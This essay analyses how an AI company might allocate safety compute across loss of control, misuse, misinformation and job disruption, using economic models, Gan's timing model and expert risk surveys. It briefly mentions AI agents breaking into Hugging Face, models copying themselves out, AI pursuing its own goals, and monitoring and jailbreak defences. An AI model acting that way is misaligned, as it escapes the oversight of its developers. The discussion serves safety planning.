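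Engineers solve the same kind of problem when they divide power among communication channels. *Water Filling in Communications* (Gowers, Hill and colleagues) describes the task as maximising a sum of logarithms under a fixed total. The name comes from picturing the power as water poured into a container with an uneven floor, where it covers the lowest parts first and reaches the highest only if there is enough. TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling* gives an exercise with four channels whose floors are at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5, and a total power of 4. The water level settles at 2.5, so the channels get 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The fourth channel gets power only when the total exceeds 7.

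The floors for the three risks have heights *b*/*w* of about 0.17, 0.33 and 4. The water reaches only 1.33, so the third risk receives nothing, though it would receive compute if a larger budget raised the water above 4. A zero share can therefore result from a small budget as well as from a small risk.

Small errors in the division only slightly reduce the harm prevented. With the original two risks, the best split prevents about 166 units of harm, and an even split prevents 161, or 3 percent less. Favoring the wrong risk, with 30 units of compute for the heavier and 70 for the lighter, prevents 146, or 12 percent less than the best split. A company that has ranked the risks roughly correctly therefore gains little by adjusting the split by a few percentage points.

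### When returns are not logarithmic

The logarithmic curve models returns on a problem of unknown difficulty, so it stops being a good guide once the company knows something definite about the resources required. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that requires 1,000 units. Any investment below 1,000 units has no chance of solving the problem on its own.

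Many AI experiments have a minimum useful size. If a form of deception appears only in large models, for example, a team that can train only a small one learns little about it. Suppose a project on the third risk needs 20 units of compute, would prevent 18 units of harm and is worthless with less compute. The marginal return on its first unit is zero, so a company that looked only at first units would reject it. The company should instead compare the project's whole benefit with the whole loss elsewhere. Taking 20 units of compute from the other two risks would allow about 16.4 more units of harm, so the company should fund the project in full. If the project would prevent only 16 units of harm, the company should give it nothing.

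When returns increase, the division that equalises marginal returns can be the worst one. If two projects each prevent harm in proportion to the square of their compute, an even split equalises their marginal returns but prevents half as much harm as giving all the compute to either project. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem but are more likely to increase within an organisation. A safety team is closer to an organisation than to a whole problem, so companies should check whether individual projects need a minimum amount of compute when funding them.

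Sometimes a company instead knows the most compute a solution could require. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve with 100,000 units of resources. There may also be a quicker method that nobody has found. Returns are roughly logarithmic while researchers look for the quicker method, but the chance of success jumps as spending approaches 100,000 units. For some dangers, the slow method might be to check every action of every agent with a large, expensive model. If the budget covers the whole method, the last part of the spending may be worth more than the middle.

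Cotton-Barratt excludes routine tasks that people repeat many times at a known cost, and running classifiers on live traffic is close to this. If all requests are equally risky, each unit spent on coverage prevents the same amount of harm until the classifier covers all the traffic. When that constant return is above λ, the company should cover all the traffic before it gives more to research. Research on a better classifier can still have logarithmic returns.

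A problem may also have no solution, or none within reach. Cotton-Barratt's examples are a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, and sending people to other stars, which is too hard to achieve soon. In both cases tractability can be close to zero, and the earlier reassurance about errors in estimating difficulty no longer holds. For this reason, people who agree about how bad loss of control would be can still disagree about how much of the budget to spend on it. Someone who thinks that experiments on current models can't show how to control much more capable ones will put the return on such experiments near zero, even if they consider loss of control by far the gravest of the four risks. Someone who gives the experiments a 20 percent chance of leading to a solution might give them most of the budget.

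### Adding researchers

So far compute has been the only input, but research also needs people. A standard way to combine them is

output = labour^(1−*a*) × compute^*a*,

which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent *a* is the compute elasticity: with labour fixed, 1 percent more compute raises output by about *a* percent.

Suppose the harm prevented rises with the logarithm of research output, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The logarithm of output is (1 − *a*) times the logarithm of labour plus *a* times the logarithm of compute. With the number of researchers fixed, the benefit of extra compute becomes

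*a* × *w* × ln(1 + *c*/*b*),

where *b* now means existing compute. The company should therefore divide compute according to *a* × *w* instead of *w*. By the same reasoning, it should divide its researchers according to (1 − *a*) × *w*.

If the heavier of the two risks has an elasticity of 0.2 and the lighter one 0.6, their weights for compute become 12 and 18, and the best split of the 100 units changes from 70 and 30 to 38 and 62. Their weights for labour are 48 and 12. If the company also has 100 researchers, and 10 people elsewhere already work on each risk, it should assign 86 researchers to the heavier risk and 14 to the lighter one, even though the lighter risk gets most of the compute.

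| | Weight | Compute elasticity | Compute | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier risk | 60 | 0.2 | 38 | 86 |
| Lighter risk | 30 | 0.6 | 62 | 14 |

The heavier risk would get no compute if its elasticity were only 0.02, because its first unit would return 0.12, less than the 0.16 that the lighter risk would still return after receiving the whole budget. The heavier risk would be just as serious, so the company should respond with staff and money from another budget. Under this formula, a company free to spend cash on either input would put a fraction *a* of each risk's money into compute and the rest into people.

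If every risk has the same elasticity, however, the value of that elasticity does not affect the split. Multiplying all the weights by 0.45 or by 0.67 lowers every marginal return in the same proportion, so the split stays at 70/30. Elasticities affect the split only to the extent that they differ between risks.

### The 0.45 exponent

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the 0.45 exponent in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, while estimating how much AI assistance speeds up AI research. The figure is a judgement, and Greenblatt also considers compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the same staff, doubling compute raises output by 23 percent at 0.3 and 62 percent at 0.7. Greenblatt expects the formula to hold roughly for increases of up to about thirtyfold in either input, and perhaps not beyond.

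Labour in this formula means how fast the existing staff work. Redwood Research explains that a company gains much less from growing its staff by some factor than from speeding up the existing staff by the same factor. A safety team that doubled its headcount would therefore gain less than the labour exponent of 0.55 implies.

Other estimates give compute a larger role. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes an estimate of about two-thirds for the compute exponent, but criticises the data behind such figures, which omit, for example, research done outside the AI companies. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input, partly to keep the model simple.

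Researchers also disagree about whether any fixed exponent is right. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the answer depends on whether labour and compute are complements, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a formula that treats them as complements, under which even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold if compute stayed fixed, whereas the Cobb-Douglas formula has no such ceiling.

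The same limit would apply in reverse to a safety team with plenty of chips and few people. If the two inputs start with equal weight in this formula, the compute elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.39 when compute rises tenfold and staff stays the same. Returns from adding chips to a small team would therefore fall faster than a fixed exponent predicts.

All these figures describe research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which suggests a lower exponent for safety, but work that uses few chips today might still benefit greatly from more. An average for safety research would not help much either, because the split depends on differences between risks. Even within loss of control, a mathematical proof about how agents behave may need almost no compute, unlike experiments that train deceptive models.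 Later sections give the evidence for each risk.

AI research agents could raise the elasticity. If agents could do all the work of human researchers, a company could use compute for both labor and experiments. Under Greenblatt's exponents, it would do best to spend 55 percent of a project's compute on running agents and 45 percent on their experiments. Doubling the total would then double the output, which is an elasticity of 1. The elasticity would stay low wherever progress depends on something agents can't supply.

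Past growth is a poor basis for estimating any of these exponents, because companies tend to increase labour and compute together. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers proportionally more compute when they become more productive, and that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below 50 percent.

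One experiment proposed in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, randomising compute budgets, would separate the two effects. A company could give extra chips to a random half of its safety projects on each risk and compare progress six months later. It would first have to decide how to measure progress, which is easier for a classifier, where it can use the error rate, than for research on deception.

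## Risks that interact, and when to spend

The previous section gave each risk its own curve and added up the harm prevented. That works as long as the value of preventing one harm doesn't depend on what happens with the others, but it does depend on them if one catastrophe could end everything. The equal-marginal-return rule also applies to a single moment, but a company gets its compute month by month and has to decide what to do first.

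### When any one catastrophe ends everything

Suppose that loss of control and misuse could each end civilisation, and that the two risks are independent. People survive only if neither catastrophe happens, so the chance of survival is a product:

survival = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂).

If loss of control has a probability of 50 percent and misuse 10 percent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Halving the misuse risk to 5 percent raises that chance to 47.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points. The same work would add 5 points if misuse were the only risk. The gain is smaller here because loss of control would prevent survival half of the time anyway.

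Cutting loss of control by five points instead, from 50 to 45 percent, would add 4.5 points to the chance of survival. A one-point cut in the larger risk therefore adds 1.8 times as much as a one-point cut in the smaller one. The company can still use the equal-marginal-return rule, but it should first divide the marginal return on each risk, in percentage points, by the chance of surviving that risk.

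This correction is small unless at least one of the risks is large. With risks of 10 and 5 percent, cutting the larger one by a percentage point is worth about 6 percent more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. Someone who thinks both risks are below 10 percent can simply add up the reductions.

Instead of multiplying survival probabilities, a company can add cumulative hazards. The cumulative hazard of a risk with probability *p* is −ln(1 − *p*), and the hazards of independent risks add up. Here they are 0.69 for loss of control and 0.11 for misuse, for a total of 0.80, and e^(−0.80) equals the same 45 percent. Removing 0.05 of hazard raises survival by the same proportion whichever risk it comes from. A company that estimates its results in hazard can therefore add them up, while one that uses percentage points will undervalue work on the largest risk.

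### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study catastrophes that leave the world poorer but don't end it. They show that judging large projects one at a time can lead to bad decisions, even when the estimates for each project are right.

In their simplest example, two future catastrophes are certain unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor. People would give up 40 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe if the other were still going to happen. That is more than the 35 percent cost, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but doing both is worse than doing one.

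| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so the second payment hurts them more. The second project is then worth only 33 percent of remaining consumption but still costs 35 percent.

Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If *B* is the benefit of a project and *K* its cost, both measured as proportional changes in welfare, society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

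(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Choosing projects one at a time, best first, can miss the best combination. In one of their examples, the first project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first project is the best single choice, scoring 1.33. Adding the other two raises the score to 1.37, but the best option is to do only those two, which scores 1.41.

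They also apply the rule to seven real dangers, including a pandemic, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes, using figures they describe as rough. Each project to avert one of these dangers passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. But with moderate aversion to risk, society should fund only five of them, leaving out the projects for climate change and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should add the climate change project and drop those for bioterrorism and storms.

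A company with a fixed safety budget avoids most of this problem. The multiplying costs determine how much society should spend in total, but the company's total is already set, and even hundreds of millions of dollars of compute is tiny compared with world consumption. Only the sum of the benefits then matters. Martin and Pindyck's formulas imply that other catastrophes raise every benefit in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Their warning would apply to safety work with large costs outside the budget, such as safeguards so strict that much of the economy could not use AI.

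Other catastrophes can make preventing one more valuable, which is the opposite of their effect in the survival product. In the two-catastrophe example, people would give up 33 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40 percent if the other were also coming. A second disaster makes people poorer, so they have more to gain from avoiding the first. But if the second disaster would kill everyone, nobody would be left to benefit. The value of preventing an AI-assisted pandemic therefore depends partly on whether people would survive the other dangers.

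One project can also reduce two risks. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a policy against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism, and they treat the two as a single catastrophe with a combined rate of occurrence. A company could do the same with a monitor that detects break-ins by both human attackers and its own agents. The company should count the monitor's benefits under both risks but its compute only once.

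### Harms that add up

Unlike improvements in the chance of survival, savings in lost wages can usually be added together. If one programme saves 10,000 translators $5,000 each and another does the same for 10,000 call-centre workers, together they save $100 million. Neither programme makes the other less valuable unless they help the same people. A family that loses two incomes probably suffers more than twice as much as a family that loses one, for the same reason that a second catastrophe hurts more in Martin and Pindyck's model.

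Much of the harm from misinformation also adds up roughly this way, voter by deceived voter. This may not hold if fake recordings become so common that people stop believing real ones.

A high risk of extinction still lowers the value of preventing these harms if they are far enough in the future. Someone who expects a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years should halve the value of wages saved after that, but should hardly discount wages saved next year. A pessimist about loss of control therefore has a reason to prefer economic projects that help workers soon.

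### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan models how a company should use its compute while AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the reference case, the company uses 50 percent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Gan assumes these shares for illustration. Total compute doubles every six months.

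The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard in any month is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

State risk builds up for as long as models of a given ability are in use, because they have new opportunities each month to act against their developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and depends on how much ability the model gains rather than how long the training takes. Slowing development therefore increases total state risk but doesn't change step risk.

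*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. If safety research gets *s* percent of compute, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5)).

The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use. At the reference share of 5 percent, the company takes about eight months to halve the hazard. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

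With the reference shares, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then lets the company move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. Capabilities research keeps its 50 percent share, so AI advances on the same dates. Customers lose the same amount of service in each of the last three rows of the table.

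| Share of compute for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75.0 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 percent |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent | 51.0 percent |

Of the 24-point improvement, about 17 points come from moving more compute to safety and almost 7 from moving it early.

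These results depend on assumed risks. The 75 percent comes from an AI Futures Project scenario in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In the same scenario, the probability falls to 40 percent under stricter regulation. Gan interprets this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works, so its results cannot be evidence that it does. If the starting probability is 25 percent, early spending lowers it to 14 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the starting probability is 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it by little more than one percentage point.

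### The case for spending early

A safety discovery lowers the hazard only for the rest of the period, so one made on the last day comes too late to help. Timing matters a great deal in Gan's model because three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of AI's progress towards the endpoint.

"Early" refers to AI's level of ability, and because progress accelerates, the early stage takes up most of the 18 months. By Gan's formula, AI reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months. The plan that starts at 25.8 percent keeps that share for about 12 months. The model therefore supports doing most of the research before the final rush, but not necessarily all of it now.

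In the model, another reason to spend early is that taking a tenth of the compute from customers hurts them less than it would later, because at first there is less compute and the AI models are worse. This reason doesn't apply if the company has already fixed safety's share of its compute. The company can then choose only which safety work to do first, unless it arranges for safety to use more than its share now and less later.

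Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the number of chips, so the company learns as much from five percent of a small total as from five percent of a total eight times as large. If more chips produce more knowledge, as they probably do for experiments that train models, early spending loses some of its advantage. Gan finds that when the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute no longer favours moving safety work ahead of customer service, although the danger still to come does.

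The main argument for waiting is that AI agents may soon make safety research much more productive. In Gan's baseline, the company should raise safety's share relative to customers' over time only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5 percent a month, which means doubling about every 13 months. AI agents might achieve this, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

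Fast progress also leaves less time to do safety research with each generation of agents. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if companies replace their models twice as quickly, they have half as long to use models at a given level of ability for this research. A company that postponed its alignment research until it had better agents might then have only a few months to use them before the next, more dangerous generation arrived. It could reduce this risk by preparing experiments and measures of success in advance, so the agents could start work at once.

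### Which risks early spending fits

Gan's model treats safety as one thing, so it can't show how to divide safety compute among the four risks. It doesn't include displaced workers or deceived voters. It also assumes that knowledge keeps protecting people without using more compute, which leaves out safeguards that use compute on every request.

The model does suggest a rule for existential risks. If each risk had its own stock of knowledge, the value of another unit of knowledge about a risk would equal the remaining hazard from that risk. If loss of control has twice as much remaining hazard as misuse, and research is equally productive on both, loss of control should get four times as much compute under the square-root returns that Gan assumes. It should get only twice as much under the logarithmic returns in the previous section, if there is no existing effort on either risk. The shape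 of the returns can therefore matter as much as a large disagreement about the size of the risks.

Gan's case for early spending fits research on loss of control best, because the findings can carry over to later models and the worst danger comes from models that don't exist yet. It fits less well if the findings stop working on stronger models. When Gan assumes that half of the initial knowledge has lost its effect by the endpoint, the probability of catastrophe under the constant 14.5 percent share rises from 58 to 77 percent. That favours research on methods likely to work on later models over fixes for the current one.

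Safety tests have a more specific deadline, because they help only if the company can still act on the results. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that research on evaluating risk is much less useful if developers cannot hold back. A company should therefore schedule compute to run these tests before each decision to train or release a model.

Protection against misuse requires spending both before and after a model's release. The company should develop and test a classifier before it releases a model that could help someone make a weapon. After that, the classifier's compute has to grow with traffic. The company cannot do this work in advance, because the classifier can only check requests once they arrive. The same applies to monitors for the company's own agents, although these mostly address loss of control.

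The compute needed to address misinformation depends on how many people use the product and on events such as elections. A company can prepare a system for detecting coordinated fake accounts well before a vote, but most of the checking has to happen during the campaign. Economic disruption also tends to call for later spending, because researchers can't measure how a technology affects jobs until firms start using it. Some early work is still valuable, since researchers need data from before the change for comparison.

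These patterns fit together fairly well, since the company can put more compute into research on loss of control while traffic is still low. But it could treat the early research share as permanent and end up with too little compute to check its traffic, or let safeguards take compute from research before the research is done.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the extent to which work done for safety also makes AI systems more capable. OpenAI's honesty training is a likely example. If faster progress increases risk, the company should subtract this effect:

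net benefit = harm prevented − (spillover × harm from the same compute spent on capabilities).

Suppose a unit of compute spent on alignment training prevents 10 units of harm but has a spillover of 0.2, so it also advances capabilities a fifth as much as capabilities research would. If a unit of capabilities research causes 20 units of harm, the spillover causes 4, and the net benefit is 6. A misuse classifier that prevents 7 units of harm and has no spillover would then be the better choice, although it prevents less harm directly.

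Gan also tests a spillover of 0.2, which makes little difference in the model. With half of compute going to capabilities research and 14.5 percent to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 58.05 percent without spillover and 58.68 percent with it. Spillover removes about 4 percent of the reduction from the original 75 percent. Capabilities research already gets much more compute than safety research, so adding a fifth of the safety compute to it speeds up progress by only about 2 percent. The effect could be larger for a safety project that removed a major obstacle to building more capable agents.

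Spillover also reduces customers' losses in Gan's model, because better models arrive sooner. A regulator who knew this in advance could move more compute to safety without increasing those losses. In the main case, a regulator who doesn't know it chooses a plan that leaves the probability of catastrophe between 5 and 6 points higher than the best plan would. This is a reason to measure spillover, but it matters less to a company whose safety budget is already fixed.

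Faster progress might even reduce the danger if safety research achieves very little, because slower progress would then mainly prolong people's exposure to each generation of models. For one plan with more safety compute, Gan finds that slowing capabilities research stops helping when safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline. Someone that pessimistic about safety research would have less reason to worry about spillover, but also little reason to spend compute on safety research.

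Lifland and colleagues propose a way to discourage spillover without asking auditors to separate safety from capabilities. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25 percent, on safety work and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. They would have less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work because rivals would see the results. But publication would also spread any capabilities improvement that safety work unavoidably produced, so companies should be more careful about spillover under this rule.

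Counting spillover shifts some compute from training methods that make agents more useful, which mostly address loss of control, to classifiers, labour market studies and research that only detects bad behaviour. On Gan's figures the shift should be small, and a company shouldn't use spillover as a reason to abandon alignment research.

### Holding compute in reserve

These calculations all start from a list of known risks. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that their list of seven catastrophes may be incomplete, and a company's list of four could be too. New dangers can also appear within a known category, as when OpenAI had to expand its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company might therefore hold back some of its safety compute for needs it hasn't yet identified.

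Unused chip time can't be saved for later, so the company should use the reserve for work it can interrupt, such as long experiments that save their progress, and keep the right to reassign the chips within hours. It should not run safeguards for live traffic on the reserve, because stopping them would leave customers' requests unchecked.

In the two-risk example in the previous section, the best division of 100 units of compute prevented 166 units of harm. If the company held back 10 of those units and the stoppable work achieved nothing, it would prevent about 159, a loss of nearly 8. If a new risk then appeared with a weight of 30, the same as the lighter of the two, and only 1 unit of existing effort, using the 10 reserved units on it would prevent about 72 units of harm. Holding the reserve would therefore prevent more harm on average if the chance of such a risk appearing were above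 about 11 percent, assuming the company would otherwise do nothing about it.

That assumption favors holding a reserve, because a company that could immediately move compute from its existing projects would get the same benefit without holding anything back. A reserve is valuable only to the extent that moving compute is slow, for example because managers defend their budgets or because an interrupted training run has to start again. OpenAI's superalignment team might have gained a lot from a reserve with clear rules for using it, since managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips.

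Growth in compute also reduces the need for a reserve. A fixed share of a growing total provides new chips every month, which the company can assign without taking any from existing work. In Gan's scenario, a fixed safety share provides twice as many chips after six months. The company could then give a new risk as much compute as all its safety work uses today, minus whatever it had already added to safeguards to handle growing traffic.

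## Expert surveys and forecasts of risk and tractability

To use the formulas in the previous two sections, a company needs to know how large each risk is and how much it would fall with further work. Nobody can measure either directly, so researchers ask experts. Most surveys are about the size of the risks, and few cover the effect of further work.

### Research areas ranked by specialists

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, about half of them academics. They chose the broad fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions.

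Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas, two that respondents thought important but hard, and the bottom two.

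| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
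| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 4 |
| Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Specialists clearly preferred tests and monitoring to theory, but they didn't clearly prioritize one risk over another. Of the top five areas, two mainly address misuse, two mainly address loss of control, and one, forecasting new abilities, helps with both.

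The exact order means little because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the weapons tests had scored that area's importance a point lower, it would have dropped from second place to fifth. Raters agreed most on detecting hidden abilities in models, where 16 people's ratings had an average variance of 0.29, and least on building AI systems whose behaviour people can verify, where 12 people's ratings had a variance of 2.80. For comparison, the variance would be about 4 if half the raters had answered 1 and half 5.

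The survey doesn't help with misinformation or economic disruption. O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and social research, and they dropped 29 technical areas that had too few ratings. One of these was detecting and attributing AI-generated output, which could help against misinformation. Its absence from the ranking doesn't show that experts thought it unimportant.

Within misuse and loss of control, a company can use the scores to choose projects if it adjusts for scale. Respondents were thinking of $10 million, but a large company's safety compute may be worth hundreds of millions. Such a company could therefore take on some of the work that respondents thought too hard for $10 million, such as stopping models from copying themselves to outside computers. But much of that work is security engineering, which may need staff more than chips. Even for the top-ranked work on dangerous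 abilities, five of the 31 respondents who favoured it wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for talented people.

The tractability question also covers neglectedness, because it asks about a fixed sum on top of existing work. A rating of 4 means stronger agreement than a rating of 2, but not twice as much harm prevented, so the scores can't be read as marginal returns. The word "measurable" may also have favoured tests, because their results are easy to count.

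### Surveys that compare unlike risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covered all four risks. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about on a list of 24, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. They did this once assuming no new AI-specific precautions, and again assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments.

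The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to rights and institutions. Without new precautions, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing such harm, AI pursuing its own goals about 17 percent, and false information 13 percent. With precautions, the estimates fell to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 9 percent for AI pursuing its own goals, and between 5 and 10 percent for false information. The estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11 percent with precautions, higher than the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals.

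That last comparison is weaker than it looks because a loss of $100 billion, about $12 for each person alive, counts as the same level of harm as a million deaths. The experts may have agreed that a $100 billion loss from unemployment is fairly likely without thinking it nearly as bad as a pandemic. A company would have to separate the kinds of harm and weigh them itself.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the drop from 21 to 12 percent as a measure of tractability, since a higher starting figure leaves more room to fall and they did not ask how tractable each risk is. With precautions, the experts' probability estimates fell by 43 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and by about 47 percent for AI pursuing its own goals. The experts may have thought the two risks about equally responsive to precautions, or they may have roughly halved whatever number they started with, especially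 as the survey did not specify the precautions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress, not on precautions. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts for the US economy, which can help a company judge the size of economic disruption.

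Forecasters on the institute's panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An error that engineers can correct is neither misuse nor loss of control, so a company that sorts all its safety work under the four risks could overlook one of the most likely kinds of disaster.

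### Biological risk with and without safeguards

A company needs estimates of a risk with and without a precaution to work out what the precaution is worth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is a rare source of these estimates. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

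The median expert said 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how this would change if AI gained various abilities. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

To estimate the effect of precautions, the institute asked experts to consider a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25 percent. The median fell to 0.4 percent when the experts assumed two precautions. First, leading AI models would be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and alter them, and would have protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Second, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers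 and orders.

| Situation in 2028 | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with both precautions | 0.4 percent |

The precautions lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would save 850 lives a year on average, but an epidemic could be much worse. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on attacks by individuals, equates a rise of the same size, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Using that death toll instead of the minimum multiplies the estimate of lives saved by fourteen.

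### From lower risk to a marginal return

Converting the figure of 12,000 deaths into a return on compute takes several steps, and one difficulty is that the two precautions overlap. Suppose protection against jailbreaks alone would lower the risk from 1.25 to 0.5 percent, and DNA screening alone would lower it to 0.6 percent. The AI companies' protection then lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points if governments do nothing, but by only 0.2 points if they already require screening. A company should use the figure that matches what it expects governments to do.

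The next table continues the calculation for one company, assuming that screening is already law. Only the first row comes from forecasts, and the rest are invented to show the method.

| Step | Expected deaths prevented per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Both precautions, in the influenza scenario | 12,000 | 1.4 million deaths per epidemic |
| AI companies' protection only | 2,800 | 0.2 of the 0.85 points |
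| Allowing for the chance of the scenario | 700 | One in four |
| One company's part | 175 | A quarter of the total |
| The part that depends on compute | 88 | Half |

If the company uses 10 million GPU-hours a year on this protection, it prevents an average of about 9 deaths per million GPU-hours. The marginal return is lower. If returns are logarithmic and others' existing effort equals 1 million GPU-hours, another million would prevent only about 3 deaths a year.

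The forecasts don't help with the last row of the table because the institute asked about precautions, not the compute behind them. How well a classifier works may depend mainly on its training examples, or on how many harmless questions the company is willing to block. If compute accounted for a twentieth of the protection instead of half, the return would be a tenth as large. Tests of specific safeguards, covered in the next section, can narrow this range.

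The same calculation for loss of control would have to start from the roughly 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues found, and it would be even less certain because their precautions were vague.

### Disagreement about extreme risks

A single median also hides how much experts disagree. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028 and got the same median of 0.3 percent. A quarter of them said 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter said 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

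Because the answers vary so widely, the result depends heavily on how researchers combine them. If five people answer 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent, the median is 0.3 percent but the mean is 2.3 percent. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute usually reports medians. This is probably one reason Saeri's probabilities look so much higher, along with their longer period and broader definition of catastrophe.

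People disagree even more about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about this. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12 percent. Experts in general probably disagree less than participants selected this way, but both groups included serious forecasters.

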